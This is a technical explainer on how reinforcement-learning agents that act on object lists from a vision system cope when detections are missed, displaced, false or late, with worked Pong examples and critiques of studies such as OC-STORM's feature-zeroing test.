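# Testing how reinforcement-learning agents cope when their vision system misses objects

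## How an agent depends on the objects its vision system reports

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a numerical reward after each action. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. The agent takes one action per time step, and an episode is one full run, such as a complete game. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Training gradually changes the policy to increase the return.

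Many agents learn from the raw pixels on the screen. In others, a separate vision model finds the objects in each frame, and the policy acts only on that model's report. Vision models make mistakes, and if one misses a ball or a car, the agent has no other way to detect it. To measure the effect of these mistakes, researchers deliberately remove or corrupt entries in the report and record how far the return falls.

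Pong, Atari's table-tennis game, is simple enough to follow by hand. Three objects matter: the agent's paddle, the opponent's paddle and the ball. In JAXAtari, a rewrite of Atari games with public source code, the reward on each step of Pong is the change in the score difference, and the game ends when either side reaches 21 points. The return therefore ranges from −21, when the agent never scores, to 21, when the opponent never scores.

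### Pixels or a list of objects

The usual pixel agent for Atari receives the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, or 28,224 numbers per decision. During training, a neural network learns which of these numbers matter. No part of the network has to represent the ball specifically, so a tester cannot simply switch the ball off inside it.

Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, sort object-based methods into two groups. End-to-end methods learn to find objects and to act on them together. Two-stage methods first detect the objects with computer vision and then train the policy on the result. Only the two-stage design allows a clean test, because the policy receives all its input through a single interface with the vision model. The vision model is the perception front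 end, and the numbers that describe each object to the policy are its object features. These may be plain coordinates or a vector learned by the vision model.

A list of objects contains far fewer numbers than the image it describes. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) used their *OCAtari* software, which supplies object lists for Atari games, to train agents on the x and y positions of each moving object in the last two frames. For Pong, this is 12 numbers, four of which describe the ball.

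Many policies need an input vector of fixed length. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which each type of object gets as many places in the vector as the game can ever show at once, and each object has its own place. When an object is absent, its place must still contain something, often zeros. A transformer, a type of network that accepts a list of any length, can instead take a shorter list that leaves out absent objects.

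Whether agents play better from lists than from pixels depends on how the list describes the objects. Delfosse and colleagues found that their agents did at least as well as pixel agents on eight games. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, got more mixed results on 13 games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level, their pixel agent scored 0.69. Agents given objects in screen coordinates scored 0.62 with a simple network and 0.54 with a transformer, but the transformer scored 1.10 when each position was given relative to a chosen object, usually the player. All the object agents had a perfect list, which Derstroff and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, and they call for research on how detection quality affects performance. Using a perfect list also leaves untested a weakness of their best design, which is that no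 other object has a relative position if the vision system misses the player.

### One frame of Pong, with and without the ball

The list below comes from the opening frame of JAXAtari's Pong. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and y increases from top to bottom. The last column shows the same frame after a missed detection, which occurs when the vision system fails to report an object that is in the frame. Here the missed object is the ball, and zeros replace its values.

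| Object | Complete report (x, y, width, height) | Ball missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's paddle | 140, 96, 4, 16 | 140, 96, 4, 16 |
| Opponent's paddle | 16, 115, 4, 16 | 16, 115, 4, 16 |
| Ball | 78, 115, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When a missed ball's coordinates are set to zero, the input places the ball in the top left corner of the screen. In Pong the ball never gets there, because it bounces off a wall about 30 pixels down. A policy could learn to treat these zeros as "no report" if they appeared in training, but otherwise the input is unlike anything it was trained on, and its response could be anything. The problem is worse when positions are relative to the player, because zeros then place the missing ball exactly where the player is, as if it were touching the paddle.

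The rest of the list still carries some information about the ball. In JAXAtari's code, the opponent moves its paddle two pixels towards the ball's height on seven steps out of eight. The position of the opponent's paddle therefore shows roughly how high the ball is, but not how far away it is or which way it is travelling.

Agents do use this clue, and sometimes rely on it too much. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained an agent on object vectors until it won Pong 21 to 0. When they hid the opponent's paddle, its average return dropped to −20.88, although it could still see the ball. It did no better (−21.00) against an opponent that stands still while the ball flies towards the agent. They also trained agents on images with everything but the objects masked out, and these agents kept the full 21 points with the opponent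 hidden. Which missing object hurts performance most therefore depends on what the particular agent has learned to use, as well as on the rules of the game.

### Why a missed object hides part of the game

A game is fully observable if the current observation contains everything relevant to choosing the best action. A single list of Pong objects does not meet this standard. JAXAtari's internal game state includes the ball's velocity, but its object report includes only the ball's position, and a ball at a given position could be moving in either direction. Two consecutive lists mostly solve this problem because the difference between the positions gives the velocity, which is why object agents commonly receive two frames.

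A policy that receives two frames can lose track of the ball's direction after a single missed detection. Suppose the ball is at (121, 100), moving right by one pixel per step, and the agent's paddle is at y = 96. In one game the ball was at (120, 99) a step earlier and is moving down. In another it was at (120, 101) and is moving up. The vision system then misses the ball in the next frame. If both paddles are in the same places in the two games, the policy gets identical input, with the ball at (121, 100) in the first frame and no ball in the second. It would need the frame before these to tell the games apart. When the ball reaches the paddle's column, 19 steps after it was at (121, 100), it will be at y = 119 in the first game and y = 81 in the second. A paddle at 96 can only return balls between 92 and 116, so the agent has to move it down in the first game and up in the second.

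If the vision system misses the ball two steps in a row, the agent's two-frame window no longer contains the ball. The opponent's paddle will eventually follow the ball, but this gives only a rough, indirect clue to the ball's height.

When its vision system misses objects, an agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process. In a fully observable game, a policy π(a | oₜ), which picks action a from the current observation oₜ, can be optimal. Under partial observability, the best policy may need the whole history of observations, π(a | o₁, …, oₜ). An agent with some form of memory can approximate such a policy and estimate the ball's path while the ball is undetected, if it learned to do so in training.

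Testers can easily overlook how a missed detection affects velocities. Derstroff and colleagues compute an object's velocity as its current position minus its previous one. If a tester sets only the ball's position to zero for one step, and the software then computes velocity from the altered positions, the ball seems to leap more than 100 pixels towards the corner and then back on the next step, so one missed detection corrupts two steps. OCAtari's code sets an object's movement to zero when it has no recorded previous position, so a tester who deletes the ball's entry and creates a new one would show the policy a stationary ball for a step. Both tests might be called "one missed frame", but they may not cause the same loss.

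### Kinds of detection error, and how to count them

Vision systems make other errors besides missing objects. A false detection reports an object that is not in the frame. In Pong, for example, the score digits have the same colour as the opponent's paddle, so a detector that searched by colour alone would report extra paddles at the top of the screen. A displaced detection puts a real object in the wrong place, and a split detection reports one object as two, such as the upper and lower halves of a paddle. Vision systems can also confuse objects with one another, and Zhang and colleagues warn that current video trackers may fail when a scene contains identical objects.

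Two ratios summarise the counts. Suppose the frames in a test contain 100 real objects. The front end finds 80 of them and makes 10 false reports.

- Recall is the share of real objects found: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Precision is the share of reports that are real: 80 / 90 ≈ 89%.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Here it is 2 × 0.80 × 0.89 / (0.80 + 0.89), or about 84%.

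Most detectors attach a confidence score to each report, and the user discards reports below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision scores the detector across all thresholds by adding up the precision at each level of recall, weighted by the increase in recall from the previous level. Suppose the detector above finds 57 objects in 60 reports at a strict threshold, 80 in 90 at a middle one and 90 in 130 at a loose one. The 10 objects it never finds add nothing to the sum, so its average precision is 0.57 × 0.95 + 0.23 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 0.69, or about 0.82.

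All these numbers depend on the rule for when a report matches a real object. Delfosse and colleagues accept a match if the two centres lie within 5 pixels of each other. Under that rule, a ball reported 6 pixels off counts as both a miss and a false detection. In the example of 100 objects, the 10 false reports might be phantoms or 10 of the 20 "missed" objects reported in slightly wrong places. Recall and precision are the same in both cases, though the cases are quite different for the policy. If the rule allows each real object only one match, a split paddle lowers precision but does not change recall.

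Many detection benchmarks instead use overlap, which is the area shared by the reported and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. The same error lowers this score more for small objects. Shifting a 4-by-16-pixel paddle sideways by one pixel reduces the overlap to 0.6, while the same shift reduces it to 0.33 for the 2-by-4 ball. Delfosse and colleagues call the measure debatable for objects as small as Pong's ball, so they added the 5-pixel rule. But that rule is lenient. JAXAtari divides the paddle into five 3.2-pixel zones that each send the ball off at a different angle, so a detection that is 4 pixels off counts as correct but can still spoil a shot.

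A single recall figure also averages over objects. Each frame of Pong has three objects to find, two paddles and a ball. A vision system that always finds both paddles but never the ball has a recall of 67%, the same as one that misses each object a third of the time, but only the second ever reports the ball to the policy. A test therefore needs a separate miss rate p for each object, defined as the share of time steps on which that object is missing from the report.

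Detectors have improved a good deal on Atari, but their misses still matter. Delfosse and colleagues evaluated two networks that discover objects without labels. On Pong, the one from 2020 had an F1 score of 11%, and the one from 2022 had 87%. Newer segmentation models need only a few labelled frames per game. Zhang and colleagues built an agent, OC-STORM, on such models, but in its tests detection was still incomplete on 13 of 26 Atari games.

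### Reading the true objects from an Atari game's memory

To add errors to an object report at a known rate, a tester first needs a correct report. The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, and each game must keep track of its moving objects there. OCAtari reads the objects from this memory, without a vision model.

To find which bytes of memory describe the objects, Delfosse and colleagues had humans, random players and trained agents play each game while a simple colour-based detector tracked the objects on screen. They then looked for correlations between the objects' properties and each byte, and changed bytes by hand to see what moved. Raw bytes often need decoding because some games store a position as a grid cell plus an offset or pack several quantities into one byte, so OCAtari also contains decoding rules for each game. OCAtari's *RAM extraction mode* gives each object's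 category, position, size, previous position and movement since the last step. Reading memory is on average 50 times faster than the colour-based method.

The result is a list of ground-truth objects, taken from the game's internal state, some of which may not be visible on screen. Delfosse and colleagues compared this memory list with the colour-based detector over 500 frames per game. In Pong, the memory list included every ball the detector found, but the detector confirmed only 76% of the balls in the memory list with a trained agent playing, and only 60% with a random player. Objects can overlap or blink, and many games stop drawing some of them for a few frames after an event such as the player's death, while the memory still holds their positions. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the ghosts blink, the corresponding figure was about 60%.

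Delfosse and colleagues deliberately kept these hidden objects in the memory list because they are useful for training trackers. An agent that plays from this list with no errors added may have better information than any camera could supply, so its return is a generous baseline for failure tests. Scoring a real detector against the memory list also counts objects that were not on the screen as misses. Delfosse and colleagues recommend the colour-based list for scoring detectors.

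Injecting errors is simple when the test program has the true list of objects. On each time step, the program copies the list, removes or alters entries in the copy, and passes the copy to the policy. The game runs from its own memory, so an unreported ball still moves, bounces and scores. The tester knows exactly which objects went missing and when. With a real detector, the tester would have to estimate the error rate afterwards, and that rate would change with the scene.

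Such tests have also become easier to run. *JAXtari* (2026) describes a framework that rewrites the games from scratch, so object positions come directly from the game state instead of being decoded from memory. The framework runs thousands of games at once on a single graphics processor, which makes it practical to repeat a test at many miss rates.

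## The basic test: blanking object features at random during training

The simplest way to imitate missed detections is to overwrite an object's features with zeros on randomly chosen time steps. Zhang and colleagues did this to OC-STORM, their agent that learns to play from tracked objects. They first posted the work in January 2025, with the test in an appendix. The revised version, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, moved the test into the main text but still describes it in only two short paragraphs and a plot. Anyone repeating or interpreting the test has to infer much of it from the agent's design.

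### How OC-STORM turns a frame into an action

OC-STORM's vision system is Cutie, a pretrained model that tracks chosen objects through a video. Cutie starts from a mask marking an object's pixels in one frame and produces a new mask for every later frame. *Putting the Object Back into Video Object Segmentation* (2023) describes the method. Cutie keeps a pixel memory, with detailed features of earlier frames, and an object memory, with a summary of each object. It first matches the new frame against the pixel memory to get a noisy estimate of where the object is. A network called the object transformer then refines the estimate using the object memory.

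Zhang and colleagues give the agent the vector that Cutie's object transformer computes for each object, rather than the finished masks. Cutie's weights stay frozen while the agent learns. To check what these vectors contain, they used Boxing, an Atari game in which two boxers score by landing punches. They trained a small network on 10,000 frames of random play to redraw the screen from only the two boxers' vectors. The redrawn images of new frames showed that the vectors capture each boxer's position and state. Setting a boxer's vector to zero removes that information for that step.

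The vectors go into a world model, a learned simulator of the game. Its encoder turns the vectors for step t, written sₜ, into a compact code zₜ. A transformer combines the codes and actions of recent steps into a hidden state hₜ, from which the world model predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode ends. The policy uses both zₜ and hₜ to choose an action, so it has a memory of earlier steps as well as information about the current one. During play this memory spans 16 steps, which is 64 frames of the game because the agent acts on every fourth frame.

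The policy learns entirely from imagined play. Each imagined sequence starts from four recorded steps, and the world model then generates all the codes and rewards for 16 more. With the published settings, the policy trains on 512 of these sequences, or 8,192 imagined steps, for each step of real play.

The full agent also has a visual module, which encodes a resized copy of the frame. Zhang and colleagues kept it because object vectors describe walls and open spaces poorly, but it may also let the policy detect a ball that Cutie has lost. They switched it off for the zeroing test, so the object vectors were the agent's only view of the game.

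### Why zeros stand for a lost object

Cutie has no output that means "nothing found". Its object transformer computes an object's vector by attention, which takes a weighted average of features from different places in the frame. A second mask, the attention mask, includes a place in that average if its value is 0 and excludes it if its value is 1. Normally the mask excludes everything outside the region where the object seems to be.

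If Cutie finds no strong evidence of the object anywhere, the mask is all 1s, which would normally block the whole frame. Cutie's code inverts this mask to let the whole frame in, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a search for the lost object. The resulting vector blends features from all over the screen and varies unpredictably from frame to frame, which they found made it harder for the world model to learn.

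OC-STORM overwrites an object's feature vector with zeros whenever the mask is all 1s, so a vector of zeros always means that the object is missing. The zeroing test does the same on random steps, so it reproduces what OC-STORM does when its vision system actually loses an object.

Zeros mark a missing object more clearly here than they do for coordinates, where they also represent a real place on the screen. Cutie is very unlikely to produce an all-zero vector for an object it has found. OC-STORM's ordinary training also includes some all-zero vectors, whenever Cutie loses an object, so the agent has already trained on them before the test begins.

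The overwrite catches only losses that turn the whole attention mask to 1s. If Cutie follows the wrong object, part of the mask stays open and a misleading vector reaches the agent unchanged, an error that zeroing does not imitate. Zeroing also leaves Cutie's memories intact, because the program blanks the vector after Cutie has processed the frame. A real loss can disturb the tracking itself, so the object may stay missing for much longer than one step.

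### The procedure and what it left open

The test runs as follows.

1. Switch off the visual module, so that the agent acts only on object vectors.
2. Choose a game, either Boxing or Pong, and one of four zeroing probabilities.
3. On each time step, let Cutie process the frame as usual, then set the object features to zero with the chosen probability.
4. Let the agent play to the end of the episode with these features, and train it only after the episode has ended.
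5. Repeat the whole training run at the other probabilities, and compare the training returns.

Zhang and colleagues report that the agent performs better as detection becomes more accurate. They present the results as training curves, and the text does not give the four probabilities or the final returns. The full OC-STORM agent scores 21 in Pong and 92 in Boxing, where random play scores −21 and 0, but that agent had its visual module switched on, so its scores cannot serve as the no-failure baseline for this test.

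The text also does not state whether the program blanks each object separately or all of them together. Suppose the zeroing probability in Boxing is 0.2. Each boxer then has a miss rate of 20% under either method, but the agent's situation is very different:

| Steps on which the agent receives | Boxers blanked separately | Boxers blanked together |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxers | 64% | 80% |
| One boxer | 32% | 0% |
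| Neither boxer | 4% | 20% |

When the boxers are blanked separately, the agent can often use the one it still sees as a clue to the other, much as the opponent's paddle in Pong gives a clue to the ball. When both are blanked together, it has only its memory. Separate blanking resembles a detector that misses individual objects, while joint blanking resembles a camera that drops whole frames. Anyone repeating the test should report which one they used.

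The zeroing probability is also not the full miss rate, because Cutie makes errors of its own. If Cutie loses an object on a share m of steps, and the program blanks it independently with probability z, the total miss rate is

p = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − z) = m + z − mz.

For example, if Cutie loses the ball on 5% of steps and the program blanks it on 20%, the ball is missing on 24%. A run with a zeroing probability of 0 still has a miss rate of 5%. This could matter in Pong, where the ball is so small that Zhang and colleagues double the height and width of the image to help Cutie find it. A tester can measure Cutie's own miss rate, m, by counting the blank vectors in a run without artificial failures, leaving out steps when the ball is off the screen.

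### What a zero does inside the agent

Suppose the program blanks the ball's vector in Pong for one step. The encoder receives the same zeros wherever the ball is, so the new code zₜ contains no direct information about the ball's position. The hidden state can still contain that information, because the transformer also uses codes from earlier steps when the ball was visible. Since the ball follows a simple path, a world model with 16 steps of memory can in principle predict its position through a short gap.

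Whether it learns to do so depends on the training objective, part of which rewards the world model for reconstructing its input. If the program stores the blanked vector as the record of that step, the correct reconstruction is a vector of zeros, so this part of the objective doesn't reward the model for working out where the hidden ball is. Later steps reward this indirectly, because the model has to predict the ball's new code for the step when it reappears. The model also has to predict the reward, and the game awards points whether or not the vision system reported the ball.

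The part of the objective that trains these predictions is the dynamics loss:

L = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) ‖ g(zₜ₊₁ | hₜ) ]).

Here q is the encoder's distribution over codes once the next input has arrived, and g is the world model's prediction before it arrives. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the encoder's distribution, and is 0 when they match. Random blanking is unpredictable, so the hidden state cannot reveal whether the ball will be missing on the next step. If the ball goes missing with probability p, the prediction that minimises the average divergence is a mixture:

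g = (1 − p) · q(ball seen) + p · q(ball blank).

At p = 0.2, a well-trained world model would assign the "blank" code a probability of 20% on every step. When it generates imagined play, it draws each code from g, so the ball should disappear from the imagined game in about one of every five steps.

The policy therefore probably practises with imagined failures as well as real ones. This is an inference from the design, which Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. The four recorded steps that start each imagined sequence may also contain failures. If the recordings include the blanked vectors, then at p = 0.2 the ball is missing from at least one of these steps in 59% of sequences (1 − 0.8⁴).

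However, the imagined failures may not closely match the real ones. The dynamics loss does not penalize divergence below 1, and with the best possible prediction, random blanking of one object at p = 0.2 adds only about 0.5 to the average divergence. If the rest of the game is easy to predict, the total can stay below 1 while g assigns the "blank" code too much or too little probability. Codes in this family of world models also usually consist of many variables drawn independently, so one draw could combine parts of the "seen" and "blank" codes into a partly blanked ball. A tester can look for both problems by decoding imagined sequences back into object vectors and counting how many are close to zero.

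### Whether training returns show how the agent copes with failures

Zhang and colleagues ran no separate test phase. They argue that each new training episode already indicates how the agent would perform if the vision system failed at test time, because the blanking is random and the agent trains only between episodes. The argument is sound for a given version of the policy at a given miss rate. The pattern of failures is new each time, so the agent cannot have memorised it, and the policy does not change during an episode, so the return is a fair sample of that policy's performance.

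But the agent has also been learning at that miss rate from the start. Its world model has been trained on thousands of blank vectors, and its policy probably has too. A training curve at 20% therefore estimates how well an agent handles a 20% miss rate only if it trained at that rate. An agent that trained with a reliable vision system and met a 20% miss rate only after learning had stopped, for example because the lighting changed, could do much worse because it would have had little practice at handling missed objects.

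A low training return can also have more than one cause. Missing objects leave the agent with less information when it chooses an action. They also leave the world model with poorer data, which may slow its learning or produce a worse policy. OC-STORM's main Atari results come from a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps of play per game. If the zeroing runs were equally short, an agent with a low final return might have caught up with more training. Testing the trained policy with all its objects restored would help separate the causes. If its return recovered, the loss would have come mainly from missing information during play.

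The useful comparison is between the final parts of the learning curves, averaged over several training runs. Early in training, an agent plays badly at every miss rate, so the curves lie close together whatever effect the failures have.

### Whether the result shows robustness

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the test shows OC-STORM is robust to unstable detection. Their main finding, that returns rise as detection improves, does not support this by itself, because almost any agent that uses its object features will do better when it receives more of them. If one agent's Pong return fell from 21 to 18 at a 20% miss rate and another's fell from 21 to −10, both would improve with better detection, but only the first would be robust in any useful sense.

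Only the size of the performance loss could be evidence of robustness, and Zhang and colleagues did not test another agent under the same failures, so the result cannot show that OC-STORM's design helps. The most informative comparison would be with an agent that receives the same vectors but has no memory, since memory is the part of OC-STORM best suited to compensating for missed objects. If both agents lost the same amount, the world model would not explain whatever robustness the curves show.

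Zhang and colleagues make a different claim on their project page, that object vectors reduce the effect of noisy masks on learning. Cutie's masks can have ragged edges even when it is following the right object, and a vector that summarises the whole object may well be less sensitive to them. The zeroing test does not address this claim, because it removes entire vectors rather than making them slightly wrong.

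The experiment shows that OC-STORM's object module is sensitive to random blanking in two games when the blanking rate is the same in training and play. The full agent might lose less performance, because its visual module could still show the missing object.

### Other ways to signal a missing object

Zeros are one of several ways to fill the gap. Take the Pong ball at (121, 100), moving one pixel right and one pixel down per step. If the vision system misses it on the next step, a policy that reads coordinates might receive any of the following:

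| Signal | Ball's entry after the miss | What the policy could mistake it for |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0, 0 | A ball in the top left corner |
| Object left out | None | A moment when no ball is in play |
| Last known value | 121, 100 | A ball that has stopped moving |
| Zeros and a "not seen" flag | 0, 0, not seen | A moment when no ball is in play |

Leaving the object out requires a policy that accepts a list of any length. Brown and Berseth (2025), in *SegDAC*, built one for simulated robot tasks such as pushing a cube. A detector searches each frame for a few named things, such as "robot", "cube" and "background". A segmentation model turns each detection into a mask, and the policy, a transformer, receives a list with one vector per mask. If the detector misses the cube, the list has no vector for it. In one episode of a task where a humanoid robot puts an apple in a bowl, the list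 varied from 5 to 21 vectors.

Brown and Berseth report that their agent can still complete a task when objects it needs temporarily drop out of the list. This is surprising because the policy has no memory and cannot recall where the object was. They attribute the result to training, during which the list changes constantly, and to how they compute the vectors. An image encoder mixes information across the whole frame before the program splits it into objects, so the vectors of the remaining objects still contain some information about the missing one. They give example episodes but no measured miss rate, and this evidence does not distinguish between the two explanations.

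If the traces do help, a tester should not assume that a SegDAC agent and a coordinate agent tested at the same miss rate have lost the same amount of information. Deleting a ball from a list of coordinates removes its position completely, but deleting the cube's vector from SegDAC's list may leave part of the information behind. The deletion is still realistic, because a real miss would leave the same traces.

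A transformer also responds differently to a blank vector than to a missing one. Attention gives each vector a score and a weight proportional to the exponential of that score, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose two visible objects each score 1. If the third object is left out, they get half the weight each. If the third object is present as a vector of zeros, and the network adds nothing to it, it scores 0 and gets 16% of the weight, which leaves 42% for each of the others. A tester who switches between blanking and omitting vectors in a trained agent therefore changes its input in a way that has nothing to do with the missing object.

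Brown and Berseth trained a version of the agent with exactly five places in its object list, filling short lists with zeros and cutting long ones. It did about as well as the original at pushing a cube, but worse on harder tasks. In the apple task, it kept pace for 600,000 steps and then fell behind. Brown and Berseth attribute the worse results to cutting long lists, which can discard an object that the task requires. The experiment does not settle whether it is better to replace a missing object with zeros or leave it out, because an attention mask prevented the zeros from affecting the policy's calculations, so in effect both versions left missing objects out.

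Repeating the last known value keeps the input within the range the policy was trained on, which should help an agent that never trained with failures. For an object that moves slowly or not at all, the repeated value is nearly correct. For the Pong ball, the error grows by one pixel horizontally and one vertically with each missed step. After three misses the ball is at (124, 103), but the policy still receives (121, 100). When the vision system finds the ball again at (125, 104), the input jumps four pixels along each axis in one step, and a policy that calculates velocity from consecutive positions will overestimate the ball's speed by a factor of four. The input also doesn't show that a detection failed, so the policy cannot learn to rely less on an old position.

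A "not seen" flag solves this last problem. It is one extra number per object, for example 1 when the vision system reports the object and 0 when it does not. A designer can combine it with zeros or with the last known value. The flag is most useful when zero is a legitimate value, as it is for coordinates. It would add little to OC-STORM, where a vector of zeros already works as a flag. The flag has to vary during training, or the policy never learns what a 0 means.

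The choice of signal therefore depends on the purpose of the test. To find out how an existing agent copes with missed detections, the tester should use the signal that the agent's own pipeline produces after a real miss, as Zhang and colleagues did. To compare signals, the tester has to train a separate agent with each one, at the same miss rates. In either case, the signal must not contain information that a vision system could not provide. A simulator's true object list shows whether an undetected ball is in play, but a detector that finds no ball gives the same output either way. If the test program sets the flag to 0 only for missed balls, the agent gets information that it would not have outside the test.

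## Choosing which perception errors to inject and how long they last

Zeroing imitates a perception front end that reports nothing about an object. A front end can also report something wrong, and then the policy may get no sign that anything has failed. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) describes four kinds of error in a self-driving car's object list: missed objects, false objects, objects of the wrong class, and objects with wrong measurements, such as position or size.

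### Displaced objects

The simplest way to displace an object is to add random noise to its true coordinates. Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *See, Symbolize, Act*, did this with two vision-language models, which are general-purpose AI models that accept both images and text. The models chose actions in three Atari games without any extra training. The game paused at every frame while the model picked an action. The true coordinates came from OCAtari, and the noise followed the formula

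x′ = x + N(0, σW), y′ = y + N(0, σH).

W and H are the width and height of the frame, and N(0, s) is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Every object gets a new draw on every frame. The table gives the mean reward over 10 runs of 300 frames each.

| Noise level (σ) | Pong, Claude 4 Sonnet | Pong, GPT-4o | Breakout, Claude 4 Sonnet | Breakout, GPT-4o | Space Invaders, Claude 4 Sonnet | Space Invaders, GPT-4o |
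|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | −2.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 53 | 86 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | −3.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 57 | 43 |
| 0.2 | −2.2 | −3.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 57 | 69 |
| 0.3 | −2.2 | −3.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 88 | 66 |
| 0.4 | −2.2 | −2.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 52 | 62 |

Baghel and Chopra report that scores in Pong and Breakout fall by roughly 30 to 40% at σ = 0.1. In their Breakout data, however, Claude lost only 14% and GPT-4o 20% at that level, and the losses reached 32% and 40% only at σ = 0.2. Percentages mean little in Pong, because the scores are negative and zero is a tied game. Claude lost 1.6 points there and GPT-4o lost 0.3. Space Invaders scores followed no steady trend, and Claude did best at σ = 0.3. Baghel and Chopra point out that the aliens in that game are so close together that even random shots can hit them.

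The lowest noise level is already large. An Atari frame is 160 by 210 pixels, so σ = 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 16 pixels horizontally and 21 vertically. Breakout's paddle is only 16 pixels wide. The noise shifts the ball and the paddle independently, so the reported horizontal gap between them has a standard deviation of about 23 pixels. Only about 4% of the reported positions would fall within 5 pixels of the true centre, the rule for counting a detection as correct. The experiment therefore skips the range of errors a working detector would normally make. A tester could cover that range with standard deviations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, or σ from about 0.006 to 0.05 of the frame's width.

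These results are also weak evidence of how much a reinforcement-learning policy would lose. The models were not trained to play the games with reinforcement learning, and newer models have since replaced both. The two tested models almost certainly saw the picture as well as the coordinates, because both scored 0 in Breakout when Baghel and Chopra gave them true coordinates alone. The picture would let them check doubtful coordinates, which a policy that acts only on object features can't do.

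Wrong coordinates can be worse than no coordinates, even when the agent also has the picture. In the study's main experiment, GPT-4o scored 130 in Space Invaders from the picture alone and 65 when it also used coordinates it had extracted from the picture, most of which were wrong. Each score is an average of only two runs.

Driving simulations show that position errors can matter even when detection rates are similar. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) simulated a pedestrian stepping in front of a car controlled by Apollo, an open-source driving program. With errors modelled on a camera-only front end, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs. With errors modelled on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, it never came that close. The two front ends detected the pedestrian about equally often, and Piazzoni and colleagues attribute the difference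 to the camera's large position errors.

Their 2020 experiments showed almost no effect from position noise of up to 12% in distance and 1.5 degrees in direction. But in one of the two scenarios the car failed even with perfect information, and in the other it stayed safe at every noise level. A game that the agent always loses, or always wins easily, would hide the effect of noise in the same way.

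Baghel and Chopra drew new noise on every frame, but a real detector may place a box too low for many frames in a row. The difference matters to any policy that computes velocity from two consecutive positions. To make errors persist, a tester can carry part of each error over to the next step:

eₜ = ρeₜ₋₁ + √(1 − ρ²) · N(0, s).

If the first error is also a draw from N(0, s), the position error has a standard deviation of s for any ρ between 0 and 1, but the velocity error has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − ρ)). With s = 2 pixels, that is 2.8 pixels per step for independent noise (ρ = 0) and 0.9 for ρ = 0.9. A Pong ball that moves one pixel per step along each axis would often seem to reverse direction with independent noise, and much less often with ρ = 0.9. But an agent with memory cannot remove persistent errors by averaging over several frames.

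### False detections

An earlier study, *Refactoring Policy for Compositional Generalizability using Self-Supervised Object Proposals* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2020), tested false detections in a simplified Pacman game. The player gained 1 point for each dot eaten and lost 0.01 for each move. An episode ended when no dots were left or after 100 moves. The policies were trained with 2 dots on the board and tested with up to 10. With 10 dots, the best possible score is slightly below 10.

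To imitate a detector with low precision, Mu and colleagues randomly picked 25 boxes that fell below their detector's confidence threshold and added them to its output. They then compared training a policy network to imitate a pixel agent that had already learned the game with training the same kind of network directly by reinforcement learning.

| Training | False objects added | Mean score with 10 dots | Runs |
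|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a teacher | 0 | 8.32 | 3 |
| Imitating a teacher | 25 | 8.29 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25 | 4.43 | 9 |

The false objects made almost no difference to the imitating policy. The reinforcement-learning result is harder to interpret, because Mu and colleagues give no score for that policy without false objects. They also trained two pixel networks by reinforcement learning, which scored 4.40 and −0.41 with 10 dots and no false objects. The reinforcement-learning policy's score of 4.43 may therefore reflect the difficulty of going from 2 dots to 10 more than any harm from false detections.

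The imitating policy also had a way to recognise false objects. Each entry in its list included a small image crop from inside its box, so a false entry usually showed only background. A list of coordinates contains no such evidence, so in Pong a false ball at (60, 90) looks exactly like a real one there. If the policy's input has room for only one ball, the false one may also replace the real one, causing a miss as well as a false detection.

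A tester has to decide where false objects appear and how long they stay. Placing them at random positions that change on every step simulates detector noise. Keeping a false paddle at the top of the screen simulates a detector that mistakes the score for a paddle. A policy trained with this error present throughout could learn to ignore the false paddle.

*AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) compared missing and false information in one task. Four scripted agents viewed a simulated scene and sent each other grids of detections, which the program combined by taking the highest value in each cell. Losing up to 80% of the messages left the F1 score unchanged at 95.8%, while false or outdated content cut it to 14.0%. Much of the contrast comes from the combining rule, because a single false detection can raise a cell's value but a missing grid cannot. The agents also scored 95.8% without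 any messages, so losing messages could not lower their score. The result shows that agents can tolerate missing reports without tolerating false ones, but the size of the gap is specific to this task.

### Blank frames, late reports and lost identities

Some faults affect every object at once. For example, a camera driver may fill a late frame with zeros. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) reports that these blank frames were by far the most damaging of the sensor faults tested on a robot policy. With two of every seven inputs blank, the success rate on a task with a can fell from 100% to 51%. The robot acted on images, so the figure does not carry over to object lists, but the equivalent test is easy to run by zeroing all objects on the same step.

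A report can also be correct but late. *SwingRL* (2026) tests how a controller for loads hanging from a cable handles delayed and lost observations. A version that kept using the newest observation it had received succeeded in 44.9% of episodes with a delay of 100 milliseconds and a 30% loss rate. Success fell to 35.5% when the delay doubled, and to 10.9% when the delay stayed at 100 milliseconds but the loss rate rose to 50%. In Pong, a report that is three steps late puts the ball three pixels behind its true position on each axis. The velocity is still right, except just after a bounce, so a policy trained with this delay could learn to correct for it.

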